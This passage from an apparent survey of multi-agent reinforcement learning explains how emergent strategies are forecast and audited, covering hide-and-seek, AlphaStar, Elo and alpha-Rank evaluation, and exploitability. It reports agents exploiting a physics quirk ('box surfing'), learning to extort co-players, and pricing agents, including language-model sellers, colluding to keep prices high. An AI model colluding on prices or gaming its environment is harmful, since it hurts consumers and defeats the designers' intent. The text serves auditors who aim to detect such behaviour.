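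In Hawk-Dove, the population average settled at the equilibrium, as the replicator equation predicts. But most individual agents ended up playing almost always hawk or almost always dove. The equation can't distinguish this population from one in which every agent mixes, because the average is the same. The difference matters a great deal to someone deploying a single agent from the population.

The learning rule also changed the outcome. In Stag Hunt, agents trained by plain policy gradient ended up hunting hare. Bouteiller and colleagues then tried LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which each agent accounts for the effect of its own behaviour on its partner's next update, and all the agents ended up hunting stag. In rock-paper-scissors, policy gradient produced three groups that each played almost only one move, plus a few agents that kept switching to whatever beat the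 largest group. LOLA agents all converged on playing each move with equal probability. Each game's payoffs were the same under both rules, so these differences could not have been predicted from the payoff table alone.

Results for two agents did not always hold for the population. When a LOLA agent trained against itself in Hawk-Dove, it settled on playing hawk 70 per cent of the time, which is not an equilibrium. In a population of LOLA agents, the average rate of playing hawk was at the equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute this to random pairing. If the same two agents always met, one would become a hawk and the other a dove, and exactly half the population would be hawks regardless of the penalty for fighting. A forecast therefore has to consider how agents are paired as well as their payoffs.

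### From payoff tables to neural networks

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, vanishingly small steps and a separate adjustable probability for every action. A neural network breaks the last assumption because the same weights determine its behaviour in many situations, so an update based on one situation also changes its behaviour in others. Deep reinforcement learning adds noise from exploration and small samples of experience, and it usually trains a network partly on its own earlier estimates.

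Rudd-Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters by training pairs of agents on Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Stag Hunt and Chicken, a relative of Hawk-Dove. Simple learners that keep one number per action closely followed the replicator equation when their learning steps were small, but agents with neural networks followed it only in part. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the neural-network agents mostly ended near mutual defection, as predicted, though not from every starting point. In Matching Pennies, they moved in widening cycles, even though they used the same kind of exploration as idealised Q-learning, which would settle in this zero-sum game at any positive exploration rate by the theorem of Hussain and colleagues.

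To describe such runs, Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat an agent's parameters as a point that moves during training and measure its path. The spread measures how widely the parameters still vary late in training. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two nearby paths separate. It is negative if they converge, about zero for a cycle, and positive for chaos. The correlation dimension is about 0 if the path ends at a point, about 1 if it ends in a loop, and a non-integer above 1 if it has the irregular structure typical of chaos. The table gives their results for neural-network agents, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over eight seeds. Simple Spread is a larger task in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding.

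| Game | Spread | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 ± 0.041 | about 0 | 0.438 ± 0.042 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 ± 0.103 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 1.154 ± 0.075 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 ± 0.068 | about 0 | 0.628 ± 0.050 |
| Chicken | 0.118 ± 0.022 | about 0 | 0.760 ± 0.034 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 ± 0.015 | about 0 | 0.441 ± 0.064 |

In Matching Pennies, an exponent of 0.039 means that a small difference between two runs doubles about every 18 updates, so a forecast of the exact policy would soon be worthless. The other rows are harder to interpret. Prisoner's Dilemma and Simple Spread have almost the same correlation dimension, yet Rudd-Jones and colleagues read the first as a fixed point and the second as a noisy cycle, partly because the spread differs so much between the two games. They also describe Matching Pennies as cyclical,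 although by their own criteria a positive exponent and a fractional dimension above 1 are signs of chaos. The measurements separate steady from unsteady training better than they identify the type of unsteadiness.

Seemingly minor settings changed the results. In Matching Pennies, raising the discount factor reduced the cycling, even though the game has only one situation and discounting can't change which action is better. In another set of runs, the agents took a random action with a probability that fell during training. They settled at a fixed point when that probability fell to zero, but cycled when a small probability remained. This is nearly the reverse of the network-game result, in which more exploration brings stability, although the two concern different forms of exploration. The fixed point also leaves agents exploitable in Matching Pennies. An agent of this type that never explores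 always plays the action it rates highest, so an opponent who knows that action wins every time.

These measurements need a real training run, so a team could use them on short pilot runs but not to forecast from the rules alone. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also suggest rewarding stability during training, but they give no guarantee that a particular algorithm will produce a particular kind of long-run behaviour. Their experiments use only two or three agents and no evolutionary outer loop. PBT's copying step replaces all of an agent's weights at once, so the agent's path through parameter space jumps, and a Lyapunov exponent estimated between jumps would miss the effect of copying.

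## What training experiments have produced

The forecasts and pilot runs so far concern games with only a few actions. For games in which agents navigate, use objects or command armies, much of the evidence comes from a few large training runs that DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2018 and 2019. These runs are old, but their designers also removed components one at a time and published what changed. A 2026 study from Google does the same for cooperation. For each run, the important questions for prediction are whether anyone foresaw the strategies, whether they reappeared under another seed, and whether a smaller run would have revealed them.

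### Rewards that evolve

Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with five successive versions of their Capture the Flag method. The first version trained a single agent through self-play with a reward only for the final result, and the agent learned nothing. The second used the points that Quake III Arena awards: 6 for capturing a flag, 5 if a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who carries the flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. This agent improved but levelled off below strong human players. The third version kept these points and replaced self-play with a population. The fourth let the reward for each event evolve. The fifth also gave the agents a network with a fast part, which updates at every step, and a slow part, which updates less often.

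A test called fetch helps separate these effects. In it, two copies of an agent collect flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents. None of the agents in the table had trained on this variant of the game.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, hand-made rewards | 9 |
| Population, hand-made rewards | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, two-speed network | 37 |

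The game's scripted bots collect 14, and agents of the full design trained only on fetch collect 44. Evolved rewards clearly helped. The step from 9 to 14 is harder to interpret because moving to a population both gave agents varied co-players and turned on the copying and tuning of hyperparameters, which Jaderberg and colleagues had turned off for self-play.

Evolution changed the agents' reward tables over the course of 450,000 games. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. That reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the other team both doubled. The game's own points do not include a penalty for the other team's captures.

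Jaderberg and colleagues tracked how play changed by cutting recordings into two-second clips and having a program sort them into 32 groups of similar behaviour. Waiting in the opposing base appeared early. Following a teammate became very common in the middle of training and then mostly disappeared. Defence of the home base became more frequent again near the end, in line with the growing penalty for captures. The mix of behaviours most resembled human play after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

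The experiment doesn't show why the agents stopped following teammates, or whether the final agents would still follow them in some unusual situation. An auditor who had only the final agents' games would have little reason to test for this behavior, which is a good argument for keeping snapshots from the whole of training.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied evolved rewards to simulated football, with 32 agents playing in random teams of two. Each agent's body is a sphere with two arms that can accelerate, turn and jump. The agent receives several simple rewards, and evolution adjusts both the weight and the discount factor of each one:

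$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \alpha_j \sum_t \gamma_j^t\, r_{j,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{j,t}$ is the reward of type $j$ at step $t$, $\alpha_j$ is its weight and $\gamma_j$ its discount factor. As in Capture the Flag, match results determine which agents survive. The separate discount factors matter because players act 20 times a second, so a goal 20 seconds away is 400 steps away. That goal is worth 0.02 of its full value with a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.67 with a factor of 0.999. Evolution can therefore give distant goals more weight in an agent's learning by raising the discount factor for goals, while the agent still learns ball control from immediate rewards.

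The agents moved at random at first, then all chased the ball, and later showed signs of cooperation. Over the same period, their rewards shifted from short-term individual gains towards the result of the game. None of the simple rewards was for cooperation itself.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) compares a standard training scheme with one that adds rewards meant to encourage coordination. Players trained with the added rewards got up, ran and controlled the ball about as well as those trained without them, but they moved the ball towards the opposing goal about 30 per cent more slowly and performed worse overall. The paper suggests that a population of 16 may have been too small to tune so many rewards. If so, adding rewards to steer agents towards a chosen strategy makes training harder, because evolution has more numbers to tune.

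### Strategies that answer one another

In Capture the Flag, behaviours came and went without an obvious order, but hide-and-seek produced a clearer sequence because each new strategy defeated the one before it. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and seekers get the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each episode, no agent gets a reward and the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

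Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no reward for doing so. Training used ordinary self-play, without an evolving population or evolved rewards. The table shows roughly when each strategy appeared.

| Strategy | Episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | from the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
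| Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

Box surfing relies on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't standing on the floor. A box that the agent is holding moves with it. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, rode the box to the shelter and jumped in.

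How far a run got depended on its scale. The standard model had 1.6 million parameters, learned from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, and took 34 hours to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Progress also depended on the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agent could see, instead of showing it the whole scene, training never got past ramp use with the same amount of computation.

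The range of situations in training also affects which strategies appear, as well as how well agents cope with new maps. With walls in random places, all six stages appeared even when each team had a single agent and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages and single agents reached only two. Some of those hiders never built a shelter and carried boxes around as shields.

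Small changes to the task could have the same effect. In one variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food that kept reappearing in a central square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the room's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion samples of experience. At a fifth, this took about 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. An analyst who had tested only the two smaller squares would reasonably but wrongly have predicted a larger fort at a quarter.

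### What varied co-players change

Self-play was enough for hide-and-seek, but AlphaStar's league added exploiters. For each of StarCraft's three playable races, the league trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, making twelve agents in all. By the end of training, the main agents were rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Agents that had only imitated human games were already rated above 84 per cent.

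Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the exploiters in shorter experiments on one map with one race. On their rating scale, a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" bot scores 603. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

Another comparison matched whole leagues against each other in a meta-game, with each league playing its equilibrium mixture of members. On this measure, the three versions scored 6, 35 and 62 per cent. Without the exploiters, therefore, the agents still played well, but other leagues could exploit their league much more easily.

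The same experiments show that ratings can mislead, because agents with nearly equal ratings can differ greatly in how well they do against their most difficult opponents. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents reached 1,540. But when Vinyals and colleagues tested each agent against the past version that gave it the most trouble, the self-play agents won an average of 46 per cent of games, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture.

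Some of this forgetting happens because some strategies are harder to learn than others. DeepMind's 2019 article *AlphaStar* explains that ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on strategies that are easy to improve. An equally good strategy that needs more practice then appears weak, so the agent uses it less and gets even less practice with it. Exploiters and human data both help keep such strategies in use. Without human data, AlphaStar reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" bot.

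Training with varied co-players can also determine whether agents cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), working at Google, trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against players with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of co-player it faced, so it had to work this out from the co-player's moves.

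An agent benefits from identifying its co-player because the best response depends on how that co-player behaves. Against a player that cooperates half the time regardless of the agent's moves, always cooperating earns an average of 0 per round and always defecting earns 1. Against a player that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after the agent cooperates and 10 per cent after it defects, always cooperating earns about 0.8 and always defecting about 0.2. Agents learned to identify their co-player and switch to a good response within a single game while their weights stayed fixed, which is called in-context learning.

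An agent that adapts like this is open to extortion. Suppose a player never cooperates after its co-player defects, and cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its co-player cooperates. The co-player earns about 0 a round if it always defects and 0.2 if it always cooperates, so an adapting co-player will cooperate. The extortioner then earns 1.4 a round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

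Weis and colleagues tested each step of this mechanism separately. They trained an agent against the fixed players alone, froze it, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and further training reinforced the change until both mostly cooperated.

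Learning agents that trained with both fixed players and each other ended up cooperating. Two control experiments ended in mutual defection. One removed the fixed players. The other kept them but told each agent at the start who its co-player was. The agents then had no need to adapt during the game, so their co-players had no adaptation to exploit and no reason to cooperate.

The results held for two learning algorithms but were less stable under one of them, a standard method called advantage actor-critic. Under this method, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they then fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues introduced the other algorithm, which trains a network to predict the whole course of a game and favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. For this algorithm, the experiment without fixed players also left those players out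 of the initial training data, so that comparison changes two things at once.

It is not yet clear whether the mechanism works for language models. The agents in the paper are small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units and a choice of two actions, although the technology news site VentureBeat described the trained system as a language-model agent. Alexander Meulemans, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same dynamics from language models by varying the prompts, fine-tuning or underlying policies of their co-players, but the paper doesn't test this.

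Weis and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on language models that shape how their co-players learn. They place *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Piche and colleagues, among methods that explicitly model a co-player's next learning step, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, by Segura and colleagues, among those in which an agent learns over several of its co-player's updates. Training with varied co-players is meant to make both kinds of method unnecessary.

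Cooperation between agents may also be unwelcome. If the two players were competing sellers, the same outcome could be collusion.

### Which strategies people foresaw

Of these experiments, the Google study comes closest to a successful forecast. Weis and colleagues started from earlier work on agents that take their co-players' learning into account, derived a sequence from adaptation to extortion to cooperation, and then found it in their experiments. However, their game has only two actions, and they forecast that agents would mostly choose one of them, so they did not have to predict a strategy that nobody had described before.

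Baker and colleagues' forecasts for hide-and-seek were partly right. They correctly expected that hiders would build their forts around food if it was in a fixed place. But they thought that locking the ramps would be the last stage of the main game, and were surprised by box surfing even though they had written the environment that made it possible.

They were wrong again about a variant in which hiders had to protect food scattered over a large area. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This strategy was quite robust, appearing under three different penalties for going near the outer wall, although one version took four times as much experience as another.

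Although AlphaStar began with human strategies, Diego Schwimer, a professional player who advised the project, called its play "unimaginably unusual" in DeepMind's article. Grzegorz Komincz, another professional, said in the same article that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Experts may be able to find faults in play that they could not have predicted.

There is little evidence of how much results vary across seeds in the most expensive runs. AlphaStar's main result comes from one 44-day league. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues report variation across the 30 agents of a population, but those agents play and copy one another, so they aren't equivalent to 30 independent runs.

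Baker and colleagues trained with three seeds and describe the same six stages for all three. Three runs are too few to show that a strategy has a high probability of appearing, because one that appears in 37 per cent of runs would appear in all three about one time in twenty. With ten runs, the number in Weis and colleagues' main experiment, a strategy that appears in 74 per cent of runs would appear in all ten about as often.

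### Playing strength is easier to forecast

An agent's playing strength is often easier to predict than its behavior. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained many versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play algorithm for board games, on Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength grew as a power of the number of network parameters when computing power was not the bottleneck, and as a power of computing power when the network was the best size for the computing power available. The exponents were nearly identical for the two games.

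Such a law translates directly into results. If $s = 10^{r/400}$ is the strength of a player with Elo rating $r$, the Elo formula gives the first player a chance of $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$ of winning. If strength is proportional to $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, this becomes

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{N_1^{\alpha}}{N_1^{\alpha} + N_2^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ were 1, a network twice as large as its opponent would win two games in three, and one ten times as large would win ten in eleven. Only the ratio of the sizes matters, so a team could measure $\alpha$ on small networks and forecast matches between large ones. But the formula doesn't describe how either player wins and, like any forecast from Elo ratings, can't represent a cycle.

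Hide-and-seek shows how poorly shorter runs can predict strategy. A run that stopped at 300 million episodes would have suggested that locking the ramps was the hiders' final defence, even though it had lasted almost three times as long as they took to start doing so. Extending the run to 380 million would have shown otherwise. Hiders' rewards wouldn't have been a reliable guide either, because they kept falling even after hiders discovered how to stop box surfing. Small teams probably often had too little time to lock every box.

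Small runs can help designers choose between training methods. AlphaStar's comparisons of league composition used 10 billion steps, while each agent in the full league processed around 190 billion over 44 days, at the reported rate of about 50,000 steps a second. Exploiters helped in the small runs, which used one map and one race. That made it reasonable to include them in the full league, but any estimate of how much they helped at full scale is an extrapolation.

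The quantization model, a theory of language-model scaling, may explain why strength improves smoothly while strategies change suddenly. In this theory, a network learns many separate tasks, starting with the most common. It could learn each task abruptly while its average performance still rises smoothly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) compares AlphaZero with this model and reports that the games AlphaZero learns from follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and a great many are rare.

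The paper also uses this model to help explain inverse scaling, in which larger AlphaZero networks perform worse. Even forecasts of strength therefore have exceptions. If the theory also holds for more complex games, agents will learn to handle rare situations last, and a forecast of average strength will be least informative about the unusual situations an auditor most needs to test.

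## Tournaments and tests with unfamiliar partners

After training, the most direct way to examine the policies is to have them play one another. A tournament requires a simulator and enough computing time but no access to the networks. It can show which policies beat which and help an auditor estimate which ones people would keep using if they could choose among them.

### From matches to a payoff table

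In empirical game-theoretic analysis, an auditor chooses a set of policies, simulates many matches for each combination, and fills in the meta-game's payoff table, as PSRO does during training. The auditor then solves the meta-game to estimate which policies would stay in use if operators kept switching to whichever policy earned more.

The method is useful when nobody has planned how the agents will interact. In the Trading Agent Competition, separate research groups wrote agents for simulated markets. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald recount in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024) that the method helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting.

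If the players are interchangeable, the table only has to record how many players use each strategy. Some early studies of pricing and bidding had up to twenty players, each choosing from three strategies. With twenty players, there are about 3.5 billion combinations if it matters who uses which strategy, but only 231 if it doesn't.

### Why one rating misleads

Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90 per cent of matches. The table gives the row agent's win rate.

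| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – |

An Elo rating reduces each row to one number. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings settle when each agent's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Here every agent wins half its matches, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning for each agent in every match, although the true chance is always 90 or 10 per cent.

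Adding a copy of A to the tournament changes the average win rates, even though the policies stay the same. The two copies split their matches evenly, while C now has two opponents that it usually beats and B has two that it usually loses to. The averages become 63 per cent for C, 50 per cent for each A and 37 per cent for B. If every pair plays equally often, the new Elo ratings put C 72 points above A and B 72 points below A. These ratings imply that C has a 70 per cent chance of beating B, but B actually wins nine out of ten matches between them.

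Population-based training constantly copies agents, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that using inflated ratings to guide it can cause problems. In this example, copying A lowers B's rating, so selection might remove B, the only agent that beats C.

The failure also occurs with real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to results from seven versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. Three of the eight form a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that uses only its value network, one that uses only its policy network, and Zen. Elo favours the wrong player in two of their three matches.

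| Match | Actual | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The last column comes from an extension that gives each agent a rating $r$ and a position $(x, y)$. It predicts the log-odds of a win, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as

$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

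Three agents with equal ratings, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.59, exactly reproduce the cycle in which each agent beats the next 90 per cent of the time. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that someone can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of an agent.

An auditor can check whether ordinary Elo is adequate by taking any three agents and adding the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Elo can reproduce the table exactly only if this sum is zero for every set of three agents. For A, B and C, the sum is 6.59.

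### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy for copies is Nash averaging. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the table, and a player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent beats the other's. This is a symmetric zero-sum game. It may have several equilibria, so the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly, which is unique. An agent's score is its average log-odds against that mixture $p^*$:

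$$n_i = \sum_j p^*_j \log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. In the original cycle, A, B and C each have a weight of one third and a score of zero. After the copy joins, any division of A's third between the two copies is still an equilibrium. The most even one gives them a sixth each, and all four scores are zero.

Nash averaging assumes that opponents choose their agents as well as possible. That makes sense for a contest in which rivals study the field, but less for an agent that will meet whoever logs on. The equilibrium may also put all its weight on a few strong agents, and then results against the other agents don't affect the scores. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

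### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) scores policies by simulating how people might switch between them. Everyone in a population starts with the same policy, and occasionally one individual tries another at random. Individuals then copy one another, favouring whichever policy earns more, until the new policy has either taken over or disappeared. No one tries another new policy until then. A policy's score is the long-run share of time that the whole population spends using it.

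Let $\Delta$ be the newcomer's payoff minus the existing policy's payoff when the two meet, $m$ the population size, and $\alpha$ the strength of the preference for higher payoffs. The newcomer takes over with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

or $1/m$ if the payoffs are equal. With $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 10$, a newcomer that wins 90 per cent of its matches is practically certain to take over, while one that wins 51 per cent has an 18 per cent chance. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. At that point a narrow advantage counts as much as a wide one. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the Nash equilibrium weights are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each strategy one third.

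α-Rank also gives A, B and C one third each in the original cycle, but the copy changes its scores. When everyone uses B, two of the three possible newcomers can now replace it, so the population leaves B twice as fast as it leaves any other policy. The last row of this table follows from the formula with a large $\alpha$.

| With a copy of A | A | Copy of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 50% | 50% | 37% | 63% |
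| Elo, relative to A | 0 | 0 | −72 | +72 |
| Nash averaging, weight | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nash averaging, score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α-Rank, share of time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

If the table includes a copy of A only because someone entered it twice, Nash averaging gives the sensible answer. But if A is twice as common among the agents that C will meet, C will win 63 per cent of its matches, and a method that ignores copies will hide this. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the table is a list of possible opponents or a sample of likely ones.

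The assumption that newcomers arrive one at a time can matter even more. In Hawk-Dove, the single-population version of α-Rank compares only the payoffs a hawk and a dove get when they meet, so with a large $\alpha$ it predicts a population of all hawks. It leaves out the losses from fights between hawks, which the replicator equation includes.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to 56 snapshots of AlphaZero taken during its chess training. The last snapshot ranked first, with a score of 0.39, but one taken 86 per cent of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones. They also found many cycles among ten agents for two-a-side simulated football. Six of those agents kept a share of the population in the long run, and the other four disappeared.

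### Games that are not zero-sum

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, which excludes most negotiations, markets and team tasks. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating that copied policies don't affect, for games with any number of players and any payoffs. From the game's coarse correlated equilibria, the method picks one where players would lose as much as possible by committing in advance to a fixed policy. It minimises the largest gain from any such commitment, fixes the gains of the policies that reach that limit, and repeats this for the rest. A policy's rating is the gain from committing to it, which is never above zero. Copying a policy repeats a condition already in the calculation, so the other ratings stay the same.

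Marris and colleagues also tested using ratings to select policies. They started with eight random policies for each player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, the population moved closer to equilibrium whether they selected by average payoff or by deviation rating. In a game that was not zero-sum, it did so only when they selected by deviation rating. The experiment used random policies and two small games, so it is weak evidence about large training runs. But it suggests that a poor rating method can affect which policies survive training as well as how an auditor ranks them afterwards.

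### Errors and gaps in the table

None of these methods can correct a table that is wrong or incomplete. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that analysts rarely know the exact payoffs and have to estimate them from matches. A hundred matches between two equal agents give a win rate accurate to within about ten percentage points 95 per cent of the time. Fifty-six snapshots make 1,540 pairs, so with a hundred matches per pair, about 77 estimates would be off by more than ten points. AlphaStar's league of almost 900 players has around 400,000 pairs.

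A tiny error in the payoffs can change the solution. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, X beats Y and Y beats Z about 82 per cent of the time, while X and Z are almost even. Nash averaging gives X and Z nearly half the weight each if Z wins 50.5 per cent of their matches, but gives X all the weight if X wins 50.5 per cent. It takes about 38,000 matches to tell a win rate of 50.5 per cent from an even one. An auditor should therefore recompute the solution many times with the payoffs varied within their margins of error, and treat a policy as unimportant only if its weight stays low throughout.

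Playing more matches doesn't show how policies missing from the table would affect the results. Omidshafiei and colleagues analysed the seven AlphaGo versions without Zen and found no cycles. The cycle that Balduzzi and colleagues describe appears only when Zen is included.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* measures this gap with population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the listed policies can achieve against all possible opponents. Suppose a table for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper, as in PSRO's second round. The safest mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which still loses an average of 1/3 per game to scissors, so the population exploitability is 1/3. Calculating this requires results against scissors, which the table doesn't include. In a large game, an auditor has to search for missing strategies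 by training new opponents.

Two policies can also have identical results but behave differently. In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma that Weis and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point a round. Suppose one policy always cooperates and another, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its co-player's last move. If the table contains only these two, they always cooperate, so every entry is 100 and all the methods above treat them as copies. Against a player that always defects, however, the policy that always cooperates loses 100 points and tit-for-tat loses 1.

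The table loses some of this information because it reduces a whole match to one average. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a version of the method that instead builds a game tree, which can represent the order of moves and what players know at each move. But simulated matches between these two policies would never reach the branch where someone defects, so an auditor needs a different co-player to see the difference.

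### Partners from outside the population

Agents that train together can come to depend on one another's habits. If one population of simulated drivers learns to keep left and another learns to keep right, both may drive without accidents until they share a road. Testing each population only with its own members would not reveal this problem.

A held-out co-player is an agent that the tested agents never met in training. Melting Pot, a suite of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, uses such co-players in games about sharing resources, dividing tasks and returning favours. The agents under test make up the focal population, and the held-out agents, whose policies are fixed, make up the background population. Scenarios with a few focal agents among a background majority test whether the focal agents can fit in with existing habits, while scenarios with a few background agents among a focal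 majority test whether the group can cope with outsiders. DeepMind found weaknesses in standard training methods that had not shown up in performance during training. The Concordia contest later applied the idea to language-model agents that have to cooperate in situations described in text.

The score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the focal agents. An agent can therefore score well by taking advantage of generous background agents, so an auditor who cares about the background agents should record their rewards too. The score also depends on which background agents are used. Passing with twenty kinds of partner is good evidence about similar partners, but it doesn't rule out failure with a different kind.

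Pricing gives a clear example of how much a change of partner can matter. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, study two sellers who set prices repeatedly. They measure collusion by

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average profit, $\bar r^N$ the profit under competition and $\bar r^M$ the profit if the sellers act as a monopoly. Sellers that train together can learn to keep prices high. But when Luo and colleagues paired Q-learning sellers from separate training runs and let neither adapt, profits could fall below the competitive level. If competition pays 10 and monopoly pays 20, for example, an average profit of 8 gives an index of −20 per cent. An auditor who tested these sellers only with their training partners would find collusion, and one who tested them only with strangers might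 find none.

The length of the test also matters. Luo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which collusion faded after sellers changed partners but could return after about 40,000 rounds, which is roughly four weeks if prices change every minute and four and a half years if they change every hour. With prices changing every minute, a pair of sellers could therefore pass a 1,000-round test and still collude within a month of deployment.

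Luo and colleagues then built a meta-game in which each operator chooses a type of pretrained policy and a rule for adapting it during play. They sorted the policies by their performance with their training partners and against a best-responding opponent. Some Q-learning policies kept colluding even with a best-responding opponent. Policies trained with UCB, a rule that favours options with high or uncertain payoffs, colluded with their training partners, but best-responding opponents could often exploit them.

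When the sellers had equal costs, every learning method tested had at least one equilibrium with collusion, so operators could end up with collusion just by choosing what paid best. Unequal costs greatly reduced collusion among Q-learning sellers. Earlier studies had found that collusion survived unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings instead of letting each operator choose.

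Language-model sellers that had colluded more before the test tended to resume colluding even after a co-player had exploited them. A test can detect this only if the partner changes its behaviour partway through, because a partner that always cooperates or always undercuts would never give the seller a reason to resume.

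## Searching for the worst-case opponent

A tournament can include only existing opponents, so to find out how badly a policy could lose, an auditor usually trains new exploiters against it. AlphaStar's league did this during training, but an auditor does it against a finished policy that can no longer adapt.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

For a policy $\pi_i$ in a two-player zero-sum game whose value to player $i$ is $v_i^*$, exploitability is the gap between that value and the policy's result against a best response:

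$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - \min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Many games have two different seats, such as black and white in chess. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore take the average over both:

$$\frac{\delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2') + \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2)\right]$$

The two values cancel out of the right-hand side because one player's value is minus the other's. An auditor therefore only needs to know how much a best-responding opponent wins from each seat, not the value of the game, which nobody knows for most interesting games.

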